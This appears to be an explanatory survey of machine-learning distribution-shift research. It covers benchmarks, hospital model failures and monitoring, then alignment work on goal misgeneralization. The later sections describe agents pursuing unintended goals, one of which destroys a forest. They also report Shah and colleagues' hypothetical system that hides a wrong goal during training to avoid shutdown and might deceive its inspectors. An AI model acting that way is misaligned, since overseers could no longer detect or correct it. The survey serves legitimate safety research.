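Koh and colleagues also examined real shifts that had little effect on performance, and excluded them from their benchmark. They trained models to identify which kinds of object were present in a widely used set of driving images, and found no substantial drop across different drivers, locations, times or weather. Other researchers had found drops on the same images with harder tasks, such as outlining each object. Many of the shifts Koh and colleagues tried in Amazon and Yelp reviews also caused only modest drops.

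In a dataset of police stops in New York, models that predicted whether a pedestrian had a weapon were much less accurate for some racial groups and locations than for others. Training models specifically on those groups or locations did not help, which was surprising because the gap looks like a typical failure under shift. Koh and colleagues suspected that the records for those groups and locations were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

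WILDS is useful for testing remedies, but it is a poor measure of how often distribution shift causes trouble, because its datasets were selected for showing performance drops. Its ten drops are therefore not evidence that deployed models usually fail.

The requirement for leverage also kept many medical failures out of WILDS. Koh and colleagues note that many medical shifts are concept shifts, such as those caused by an abrupt change in a clinical procedure, and that training data may contain nothing to prepare a model for them. The Michigan sepsis alerts failed in roughly this way when a new disease changed what a fever indicated. WILDS includes the part of the hospital problem that better training might solve. Privacy law was another obstacle, since few hospitals can share their records.

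### Hospitals in the introduction, funders in the acknowledgements

The introduction to WILDS makes a near-term case for studying distribution shift and does not mention advanced AI or long-term risk. It cites Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study on models moved between hospitals, Beery and colleagues' earlier study on wildlife cameras, and evidence that models often do poorly for under-represented groups. According to the acknowledgements, an Open Philanthropy award and a grant from the US National Science Foundation funded the project. Open Philanthropy had supported Liang since 2017 under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, so at least one funder had a reason, absent from the introduction, to care about distribution shift.

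Machine learning papers did not usually justify their research by its use to society. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) studied 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML. Only 15% explained how the work connected to a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential to do harm. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which describes the method, says the papers came from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Annotators read more than 3,500 sentences and rated how far each paper used technical or societal problems to justify its contribution. Two people annotated 40% of the papers, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages depend partly on judgement. The published version of the 2021 study (2022) adds that highly cited papers had increasingly close ties to technology companies and elite universities.

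Researchers could evidently succeed without mentioning hospitals or similar settings. This weakens the suspicion, at least for the field as a whole, that researchers describe practical dangers mainly because their colleagues demand it. Those studying distribution shift may have faced different expectations, and 100 papers on all subjects cannot show whether they did.

In 2022 doctors still had to ask the field for help. An ICML workshop on distribution shift invited Kalpathy-Cramer (2022) to speak about models failing in ophthalmology, oncology and radiology. The abstract of the talk, *Distribution Shifts in Healthcare*, ends with a plea to the audience to work with clinicians.

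### Three ways to train for a shift

Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimization, adjusts a model to minimize its average error on the training data. It does not use information about which hospital or camera an example came from. The remedies that Koh and colleagues tested all use that information, in different ways.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, concentrates on the domain where the model does worst:

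choose θ to minimise the maximum, over every group g, of the average loss in g

Suppose 90% of patients belong to a large group and 10% to a small one. Model A is wrong for 5% of the large group and 40% of the small one, an average of 8.5%. Model B is wrong for 10% and 15%, an average of 10.5%. Ordinary training minimizes the average error and so favors A, while group DRO minimizes the error of the worst group and so favors B. The algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of the groups with the largest errors during training, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted error. This is a version of Liang's 2015 proposal to train for the worst case in a family of distributions, with the family limited to mixtures of groups already in the data. It offers no guarantee for a new hospital whose patients are unlike any such mixture.

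Feature alignment tries to make data from different domains look the same inside the model. A neural network first turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and then uses them to make a prediction. A method called CORAL compares the averages of these features in each pair of domains, and how they vary together, and adds a penalty for any difference:

total loss = average error + λ × (difference in means + difference in covariances)

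The developer chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. If one hospital's stain is darker, the network can reduce the penalty by ignoring darkness. But the penalty can also remove useful information. In the study by Zech and colleagues, pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at another, but a network whose features had exactly the same distribution at both would have to predict it equally often at both. Some versions of the penalty avoid this by comparing only patients with the same diagnosis.

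Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a network to use features whose relationship to the outcome is the same in every training environment. Suppose that at both hospital A and hospital B, 80% of patients with a certain shadow on the lung have pneumonia. Among patients whose X-rays have a mark in the corner, 90% have pneumonia at A but only 60% at B. A model that uses the mark should give it more weight at A than at B, so no single rule for predicting pneumonia from its features is best at both hospitals. If the network discards the mark and keeps the shadow, one rule is best at both, and training with IRM favors that network.

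Checking this condition exactly is too hard for a large network, so the usual version of IRM approximates it:

total loss = Σ over domains of [error + λ × (slope of the error as the model's outputs are scaled up or down)²]

A slope of zero means that making the predictions slightly stronger or weaker would not reduce the error in that domain. If the model relies on the corner mark, its predictions will tend to be too weak at A and too strong at B, so both domains add to the penalty.

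IRM can only detect a relationship that varies between the training domains. If every hospital in the 1990s pneumonia project sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, IRM would have kept the misleading link between asthma and survival.

### Ordinary training is hard to beat

Koh and colleagues compared the three remedies with ordinary training on domains or groups like those the models would be used on. The table gives their scores on the datasets described above and on a dataset of online comments, where the task is to recognise abuse. The score for comments is the model's accuracy on the demographic group where it did worst.

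| Test data | Ordinary training | Feature alignment (CORAL) | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals, new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Wealth, new countries | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Comments, worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Apart from the comments, the only improvement on any of the ten datasets was CORAL's 1.8-point gain on the camera traps. Some losses were severe. On a cell-image task, IRM reduced accuracy from 29.9% to 8.2%.

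The comments are an exception because every group appeared in the training data, and training only needed to give the rare ones more weight. Even there, group DRO's 70.0% was far below the 92.2% that ordinary training averaged over all comments. CORAL and IRM did well on the comments only because Koh and colleagues' versions of them sampled the rare groups more often.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had reported a similar result five months earlier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testing system called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, including Beery's original camera traps, to compare ordinary training with eight remedies. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on unfamiliar domains. CORAL, the best remedy, averaged 67.2%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. Ordinary training also beat the best results that earlier papers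 had reported for four of the datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed this to a larger network, more careful tuning and more varied distortions of the training images. Some of the progress in earlier papers had probably come from comparing new methods with a weak version of ordinary training.

These negative results are more convincing because some of the researchers who reported them had helped develop the methods they tested. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had helped invent IRM, and Koh, Sagawa and Liang had helped develop group DRO.

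One reason for the failures is that a developer has to choose settings such as λ without seeing the new domain. DomainBed includes a dataset of coloured digits, made to show IRM's strengths, in which colour predicts the answer in training but misleads the model in testing. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data like the training data, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So IRM can work as intended, but in this case it needed examples with correct answers from the test domain, which a developer could simply add to the training data.

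Another possible reason is that the remedies work, when they do, by making models simpler. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) derived an upper limit on a model's error in a new domain that depends on the model's complexity. A complex model fits the training domains better but is freer to learn patterns that hold only there. Li and colleagues conjectured that a remedy helps if it happens to move the model towards a good balance, and hurts otherwise. They recommended ordinary training with a direct limit on complexity, chosen by testing on each training domain in turn after training on the others. Their experiments on DomainBed supported this, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that testing on left-out domains was a worse way to choose settings than testing on familiar ones. Koh and colleagues found that testing on unfamiliar domains worked at least as well, perhaps because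 WILDS has many more domains.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned whether some of the tests were reasonable. They argued that a network trained only on realistic images may have no way to learn about cartoons, and that a developer who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a better test. WILDS used such images, and the remedies did no better. Koh and colleagues remained hopeful because researchers had designed CORAL and group DRO for other problems, and later methods might make better use of so many domains.

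### Underspecification

These remedies assume that the training procedure leads to a particular flawed model and that a better procedure would avoid it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that one procedure can produce many different models that do equally well on data like the training data. They call such a procedure underspecified. The models may behave differently on other data, and the developer cannot tell from the usual test which one they have.

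For example, suppose that a shadow on the lung and a mark in the corner always appear together in the training data, and that a model gives each film the score

a × shadow + (1 − a) × mark

where the shadow and the mark each count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Every value of *a* gives the same scores on these films. At a hospital that doesn't print the mark, a model with *a* = 1 still works perfectly, and one with *a* = 0 gives every patient the same score. The value of *a* could depend on the random numbers that the developer used to start training.

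When the problem is underspecification, a model without the flaw would score just as well, but nothing in the training selects it. Other flaws are shortcuts that training rewards. Ink around a mole, for example, can reflect what a doctor learned by examining the patient, so the most accurate model for the training data has to use it.

D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained groups of models that differed only in their random starting values, then gave them "stress tests" on altered or unfamiliar data. Three of the experiments used medical data.

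Developers used images from the United States and India to train ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, the condition that Google's system screened for in Thailand. The AUCs varied more from model to model on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera type supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 for the standard test, but the smaller number did not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new type.

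Ten other models classified skin conditions. Their accuracy varied more from model to model for some skin types than it did overall, so a buyer might have judged one model fairer than another. The evidence here is weaker, because the variation exceeded what chance would easily explain for only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03). Four independent tests would produce at least one result that low about 11% of the time by chance alone. D'Amour and colleagues described the analysis as exploratory.

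The most detailed experiment tested 15 models that predicted acute kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead. It used the records of 703,782 American veterans and three network designs, each trained from five random starts. The models scored similarly on the standard test, between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure of how well they picked out the relatively few cases.

D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the recorded times of each patient's data and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Kidney injury is about equally common at all hours, but staff order extra tests at unusual times for patients who worry them. A model can learn to predict illness from this behaviour, which may differ at another hospital. The changes to the data made all the models worse and spread their scores further apart. The changes also altered the decisions of two models that differed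 only in their random seed, but mostly for different patients and times.

The experiment used stored records, and some of the altered ones might never occur in a real hospital. Kidney function also varies during the day, so the time of a test has some relevance. The experiment still shows a problem with external validation, which tests one trained model. If the vendor retrains that model with the same data and code, the old result may not apply to the new copy.

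Fixing underspecification need not make a model less accurate. A preliminary version of the kidney model without the time of day as an input did equally well on the standard test. But someone first had to suspect that the time of day was a problem. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommended stress tests designed for each application, and doubted that averaging many equally good models would be as useful as choosing the right one.

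Koh and colleagues looked for the same effect in WILDS. Across the datasets, excluding two that they scored on small groups, scores from repeated training runs varied by an average of 2.6 points on new domains and 2.0 on familiar ones. They thought training on several domains might have reduced the effect.

### When ordinary progress also helps under shift

If special training methods seldom help, making models better in general might. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. For each one they plotted accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on shifted data. The points often fell very close to a straight line once they stretched both scales near 0% and 100%:

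Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 219 models tested on a new version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. The figure was 98.4% for satellite images from later years.

With *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5, for instance, a model that is 90% accurate on familiar data is about 78% accurate on shifted data. A model that is 97.5% accurate on familiar data is about 93% accurate on shifted data. The gap falls from 12 points to less than 5 without any work on distribution shift. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not above it. A remedy for shift should put a model above the line, which is why Koh and colleagues ask developers to report both accuracies.

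The rule is a challenge to the near-term case for research on shift, because companies already have good reason to improve ordinary accuracy. But although the rule was reliable for everyday photographs, it failed on the tumour data, the WILDS dataset most like the hospital failures that had motivated the benchmark. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove this variation, but distorting the training images more strongly reduced it substantially.

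The stress tests by D'Amour and colleagues are compatible with the rule, although they also seem to contradict it. Among 50 networks that differed only in their random start, accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted accuracy on badly distorted ones, but all 50 had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, about 76%. A rule that separates poor models from excellent ones can be useless for choosing between two good ones, which is the choice a hospital usually faces.

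In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found real data on which the models that did better on familiar examples did worse on shifted ones. They argued that earlier studies had missed such cases because they compared too narrow a selection of models. In these cases, a developer who keeps the model with the best score on familiar examples will discard the one that would do best on shifted ones.

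Pretraining models on a huge general dataset before training them on a specific task has raised accuracy under shift but hasn't removed the problem. D'Amour and colleagues compared a standard network with a larger one pretrained on about 300 million images. Accuracy rose from 76% to 86% on ordinary photographs, and from 26% to 52% on photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. But copies of the larger model trained from different random starts still gave different labels to a quarter of the unusual photographs, compared with 6% of the ordinary ones. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining changed the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy under shift for camera traps, but not for satellite images. It did not make results on the tumour data more predictable.

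Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked a similar question about AI safety benchmarks. They measured the general capability of dozens of models with standard tests, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark tracked it. Many tracked it closely, including scores on a popular test of truthfulness, and also rose with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to concentrate on goals that can be measured separately from capability. By that standard, a higher score on shifted data shows that research on shift has achieved something only if it exceeds what the model's ordinary accuracy predicts.

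A benchmark can measure something valuable even if its scores rise with general capability. Patients benefit from a more accurate diagnosis whatever produced it. The correlation matters more to a funder deciding whether to pay for work that would happen anyway.

### Detecting shift and retraining in hospitals

Medical researchers have meanwhile put more effort into detecting when a model is getting worse and updating it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews this work. By March 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed 1,016 medical devices that use AI. In one study from the review, based on 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, models that predicted deaths stayed effective for more than a year and then slowly declined. In another, models of kidney injury continued to rank patients well for nine years, but their predicted probabilities became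 less accurate, which a hospital monitoring only the AUC would have missed.

Guan and colleagues also discuss a large language model, GPT-4, which chose a different answer 25.5% of the time when researchers gave it the same radiology exam questions several months apart. The questions had not changed, so this is not distribution shift. The company may have altered the model, or its answers may vary from one attempt to the next. Either way, a hospital that relies on a model run by someone else has to monitor the model as well as the patients.

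The main difficulty with monitoring is that hospitals often learn the right answers late. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a method that detects shift without them. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020, and a model that estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks. The method runs the model on a group of earlier patients and a group of recent ones, then tests whether the two sets of predictions have the same distribution. Its test statistic is

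MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

This is close to zero if the groups come from the same distribution. Subasri and colleagues repeated the test each day on patients from the latest 14 days.

The test detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two particular blood tests. After each change, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower. An upgrade to a third blood test at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift. Comparing all the pandemic patients with earlier ones showed no shift, but the 14-day window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. Models trained at university hospitals worked at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did worse at university hospitals. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUC by about 0.04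 at both kinds of hospital.

Subasri and colleagues then simulated a hospital that retrained its model whenever the test detected a shift. They report that the best version, which used the previous 60 days of data, raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model alone. That is hard to believe. Even if the updated model had been perfect, the old one would have had an AUC of only 0.56. If the updated model had scored 0.87, the original model's best result for any group of diagnoses, the old one would have scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Retraining may well have helped, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of how much.

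The detection method also misses any concept shift that leaves patients' records looking the same, such as a new treatment that saves more patients, because it uses only the model's predictions. It might, however, have detected the surge in sepsis alerts at Michigan.

The Toronto study used only stored records and did not affect anyone's care. Retraining on recent patients can erase what a model learned from earlier ones, and a model that influences treatment will later learn from the results of its own advice. Subasri and colleagues add that regulators have not clearly said which parts of a medical AI system a developer may change after approval.

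## Whether a hospital failure resembles a misaligned goal, 2019–2022

WILDS and the Toronto study treat robustness as a single quantity, which is how well a model keeps doing its job when the data change. In 2019 some alignment researchers began to argue that this mixes two kinds of failure, because a system in a new setting can lose its skill, or keep its skill and use it for the wrong purpose. If reliability research mostly prevents the first kind, it may do little about the second, the kind that worries alignment researchers, and could even make it worse.

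### Competence and goals as separate kinds of robustness

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note on the AI Alignment Forum, made this distinction. The note came out of Mikulik's work with Evan Hubinger and others on mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on some objective. Training favours models that do well on the designers' objective, so a model's skill and its goal should both look right on the training data, but either can fail in an unfamiliar situation.

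| | Stays competent in the new setting | Loses competence in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the intended goal | Works as intended | Fails at the right task |
| Pursues another goal | Succeeds at the wrong task (goal misgeneralization) | Fails at the wrong task |

Mikulik thought that success at the wrong task was generally the most dangerous failure, because a capable enough system might hinder people's attempts to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always better. Suppose an agent achieves whatever it aims at with probability *c*, and has the intended goal with probability *g*. Achieving the intended goal is worth 1, achieving a wrong goal costs L, and achieving nothing costs nothing. Then

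expected value = c × [g − (1 − g)L]

When L is 9, making the agent more competent helps only if *g* is above 90%. Below that, people would be better off with an agent that breaks down in new situations. In a hospital, a breakdown also harms patients, which strengthens the case for competence.

Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) gave the two kinds of robustness formal names. A model's behavioural objective is, roughly, the goal that an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. A model has objective robustness if pursuing that goal perfectly would be acceptable by the standard used in training, and capability robustness if it pursues the goal well even in new settings. In Hubinger's scheme, a well-chosen training objective and both kinds of robustness are together enough to prevent harmful actions. Reliability is therefore part of the scheme, since a system with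 the right goal could still cause a disaster through incompetence.

Failures of competence are hard to separate from failures of goals. If an observer infers a model's goal by treating everything it does as deliberate, the model is by definition perfectly competent at that goal, and no failure counts as one of competence. In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked for a failure of competence that nobody could redescribe as a failure of goals. Another gave the example of robots that plan their movements by searching for a good route. Engineers write those robots' objective by hand, so the goal is known, but the robots still do badly in new places because the search is too weak. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote DeepMind's paper on the subject, expected no clear divide. In a comment on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, he predicted that performance would rise smoothly with more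 data, computing power and model capacity.

### The agent that runs past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first experiments meant to show a system keeping its skill while pursuing the wrong goal. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right.

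The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end. The reward had been correct throughout training, but getting the coin and going right earned the same points in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The share of coins collected is a misleading measure here, because an agent can run into a coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for accidental hits, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see.

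Calling "go right" the agent's goal is a simplification. The agent has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward, and the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall passable, the actor ran through it each of the 114 times it got there, although the critic had given the highest value to standing just in front of the wall.

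Other games gave similar results. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line, and then offered a yellow gem and a red line, chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although it needed only half.

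Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell the two failures apart by comparing how probable a system's path would be for something pursuing a reward and for something reacting in fixed ways to what is in front of it. They tested this on artificial paths through a grid. They calculated a probability of more than 99.9% that a path leading efficiently to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, and about 7% for a path that wandered at random after the starting point changed. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

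They openly connected this to the danger of advanced AI escaping human control, and thanked Open Philanthropy for funding. But they also described it as a kind of distribution-shift failure and cited the camera-trap study. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey had presented the work at ICML in 2021 as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which described the problem in the same terms, as a robustness failure with different risks from those usually studied.

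### DeepMind's broader definition

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond systems that learn from rewards. They count a model as capable of a task if someone could quickly tune it to do it well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, a model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition doesn't require the model to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

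Their clearest example came from a project that was not designed to produce one. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When researchers substituted a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe the penalties it was receiving, so in principle it had the information it needed to stop following the bot.

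Other examples had ordinary causes. In one game, the agent had to collect apples while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Shah and colleagues trained it on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The researchers also gave Gopher, a large DeepMind language model, ten examples of sums with exactly two unknown values. In each example, questions about those values came before the answer. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, Gopher still produced the question "What's 6?"

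Shah and colleagues also listed OpenAI's InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting, but only as a possible case of goal misgeneralization, because the people rating its answers in training had been told to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded such advice. They designed many of their other examples to produce the failure, and they acknowledged that these examples give little information about how often it happens in practice.

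### The coin agent and the X-ray model

The coin agent and the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues went wrong for similar reasons. Recognising the hospital helped the network predict pneumonia in the pooled data, just as going right always led the agent to the coin in training. The COVID-19 datasets in which every positive image came from one source are even closer to the coin case, because the intended rule and the shortcut gave the same answer on every training example.

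The two systems then seem to fail in different ways. At a new hospital, the X-ray model becomes less accurate. The coin agent still crosses levels as skillfully as before, but ends up in the wrong place.

Shah and colleagues blur this contrast in an appendix, where they interpret the pneumonia network as another case of goal misgeneralization. They treat "detect hospital" as the unintended goal and recognising image features as the retained skill. The case fits poorly with the standard they set for their main examples, which requires a non-trivial task that the model does almost perfectly in the new setting. The Indiana test used only X-rays from Indiana, so the network had no hospitals to tell apart. It also still ranked patients there fairly well by pneumonia risk. Langosco and colleagues thought that failures of skill and of goals were hard to separate in models that only label data.

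If the mark that accompanied pneumonia in training accompanies good health at a new hospital, a model that relies on this shortcut will rank patients worse than chance. The more important difference between the X-ray model and the agent is probably what each can do with its skill. The X-ray model gives a score to a doctor, who may disagree with it, and its error on one film doesn't affect the next. The agent following the bad bot takes a series of actions, each of which can add another penalty.

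Some hospital failures are closer to goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this from goal misgeneralization, for which it still uses the coin agent as its example. A model could perfectly predict Epic's billing codes, or the deaths in the 1990s pneumonia records, and still give bad advice.

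Shah and colleagues also imagined a failure caused by the pandemic. An AI system learns to arrange Alice's social life at a time when she always meets friends in restaurants. After COVID-19 arrives, it learns that she prefers video calls but keeps suggesting restaurants, and falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. When Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts during the pandemic, the alert system did nothing to prevent the shutdown. No system in the hospital failures used information about people to overcome their objections, the part of the story that most worries alignment researchers.

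### Which remedies carry over

More varied training data helped the most. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in new levels. Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. DeGrave and colleagues advised collecting data on both infected and uninfected patients from every hospital, which likewise adds examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

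The amount of variety needed is hard to predict. In the maze, the agent kept using the corner as a guide even when the cheese could appear in other squares nearby, and stopped only when it could appear across quite a large region. Developers also have to know what to vary, but Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major war or a pandemic, and nobody can list them all.

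Langosco and colleagues suggested that methods like invariant risk minimization might help. These methods need some levels where the coin is not at the end. But ordinary training already did much better with a few such levels, so these methods may add little, just as they added little on WILDS and DomainBed.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is useful when the change is visible, as with a new scanner. A coin in the middle of a level is harder to flag, because the coin, the ledges and the monsters are all familiar, and every level arranges them differently. An agent can also cause the shift. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned points for chopping trees, which regrow more slowly when few are left. It became good at chopping before it had experienced a shortage, and usually destroyed the whole forest.

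Deferring to a person could in principle work for misaligned goals too. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping every rule that fits the training data and asking a human when the rules disagree, which is close to what Percy Liang's question-answering program did in 2016. They warn that requiring all the rules to agree could make a system too cautious to be useful. A simpler substitute is to train several copies from different random starts and compare their answers. This might catch the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues studied. It would probably miss the coin problem, because Langosco and colleagues saw agents from every random start run past the coin, and copies that all behave the same way would never prompt a question to a human.

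*CoinRun* describes a more ambitious remedy, an agent that kept learning in the new levels without receiving rewards there. It went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. But the method needs access to the new setting, which developers often lack.

All of these methods make a system more reliable, which can be harmful if the system has the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world works and a learned estimate of what is rewarding. Improving the model of the world will usually reduce incompetent failures, but if the estimate of reward is wrong, it also helps the agent plan more effectively for the wrong goal.

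The remedies also work only if the unwanted goal is visible to developers somewhere. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that has the wrong goal and knows that people will shut it down if it misbehaves. During training it acts exactly like a system with the right goal, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish the two. They turn to methods from outside the reliability programme, such as examining a model's internal computation or rewarding other models for exposing its flaws. Deception may help investigators in one way, because a deceptive system, unlike an X-ray model with a shortcut, must in some sense contain the information that its actions are unwanted, and researchers might find it. But Shah and colleagues add that a system selected to pass such inspections might learn to deceive the inspectors too.

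### Critch's ranking

Andrew Critch, who had helped organise the reliability workshop in New York in 2016, had a different objection to this research. In a 2020 post, Critch scored ten research areas for their value to "existential safety", meaning the prevention of risks from AI comparable to human extinction. Helpfulness is what contributions to the area do for that aim, educational value is what a researcher who cares about it learns from the area, and neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what is needed. Critch called the scores, each out of 10, entirely subjective. Six of the areas were:

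| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Theory of agents | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

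Critch gave the score of 1 because companies would mostly use progress on robustness to release AI products sooner, and because researchers in the area rarely thought hard about society and so might not foresee the effects of the technology they were helping to build. The neglect scores are low because technology companies cannot sell products that fail in new conditions. The closest thing to an exception was a 2018 paper by Tom Dietterich on robust AI and robust human organisations, which had only eight citations.

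Critch didn't rank alignment above reliability. Learning people's preferences, a central alignment topic, got the same low score, and Critch thought alignment research in general was unhelpful for similar reasons. Critch expected it to speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time to negotiate treaties about them. Critch was mainly worried about interactions among many AI systems and many institutions, which neither field studied much.

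The educational score has a more favourable argument behind it. Suppose society performs some risky operation a million times, such as letting an AI system make an important decision. To be even 55% sure that none of them ends in disaster, each must be safe with probability *p*, where

p^1,000,000 = 0.55, so p ≈ 99.99994%

Testing cannot easily establish that a system will operate safely a million times. If each operation had a 0.3% chance of disaster, a run of 1,000 would still finish without one about 5% of the time, and a million operations would produce about 3,000 disasters. Even this calculation assumes that conditions stay the same. Critch recognised that inferring safety over a million uses in a changing world from 1,000 controlled trials is a problem of distribution shift.

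### Disagreement about release dates and risks

One reader doubted that better robustness would only bring releases forward. If companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, they should release more reliable systems when reliability becomes easier to achieve. Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so much that one can treat it as the only factor. In his view, companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so robustness research mostly leads them to release it sooner.

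Epic's sepsis model fits this account badly, because hospitals had been using it for about three years before the Michigan validation showed how weak it was. Hospitals may well insist on reliability, but they can't respond to how reliable a model is until someone has measured it.

The same reader thought that many people, unlike Critch, expected much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it in training. On that view, the hard part is making sure that a system that behaves well in training continues to do so afterwards, which is what distribution-shift research tries to do.

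Rohin Shah disagreed with Critch about the relative size of the risks. He took Critch to mean that existing incentives would mostly take care of robustness and preferences, while governance would be much harder, and he rejected at least that ranking of difficulty. Shah had earlier put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% if nobody worked on alignment out of concern for the long-term future, and his estimate was no higher mainly because incentives were already strong. He suggested that he and Critch might agree about incentives and differ about governance, where he was much more optimistic than Critch. A 10% chance of such a catastrophe is still enormous, so someone could accept Critch's account of incentives and still want to fund more alignment research.

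### The incentive argument and its limits

Stronger evidence that unreliable models harm patients and waste money strengthens the incentive argument, because it gives hospitals, insurers, regulators and software companies more reason to pay for a solution. A funder worried about extinction could then leave the work to them and support something that nobody else will. *Safetywashing* later found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, which gave such funders a related reason for caution.

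This argument is fairly convincing for the failures common in the medical literature. A pneumonia model that fails at another hospital is a commercial problem, and its makers will want to fix it once customers notice.

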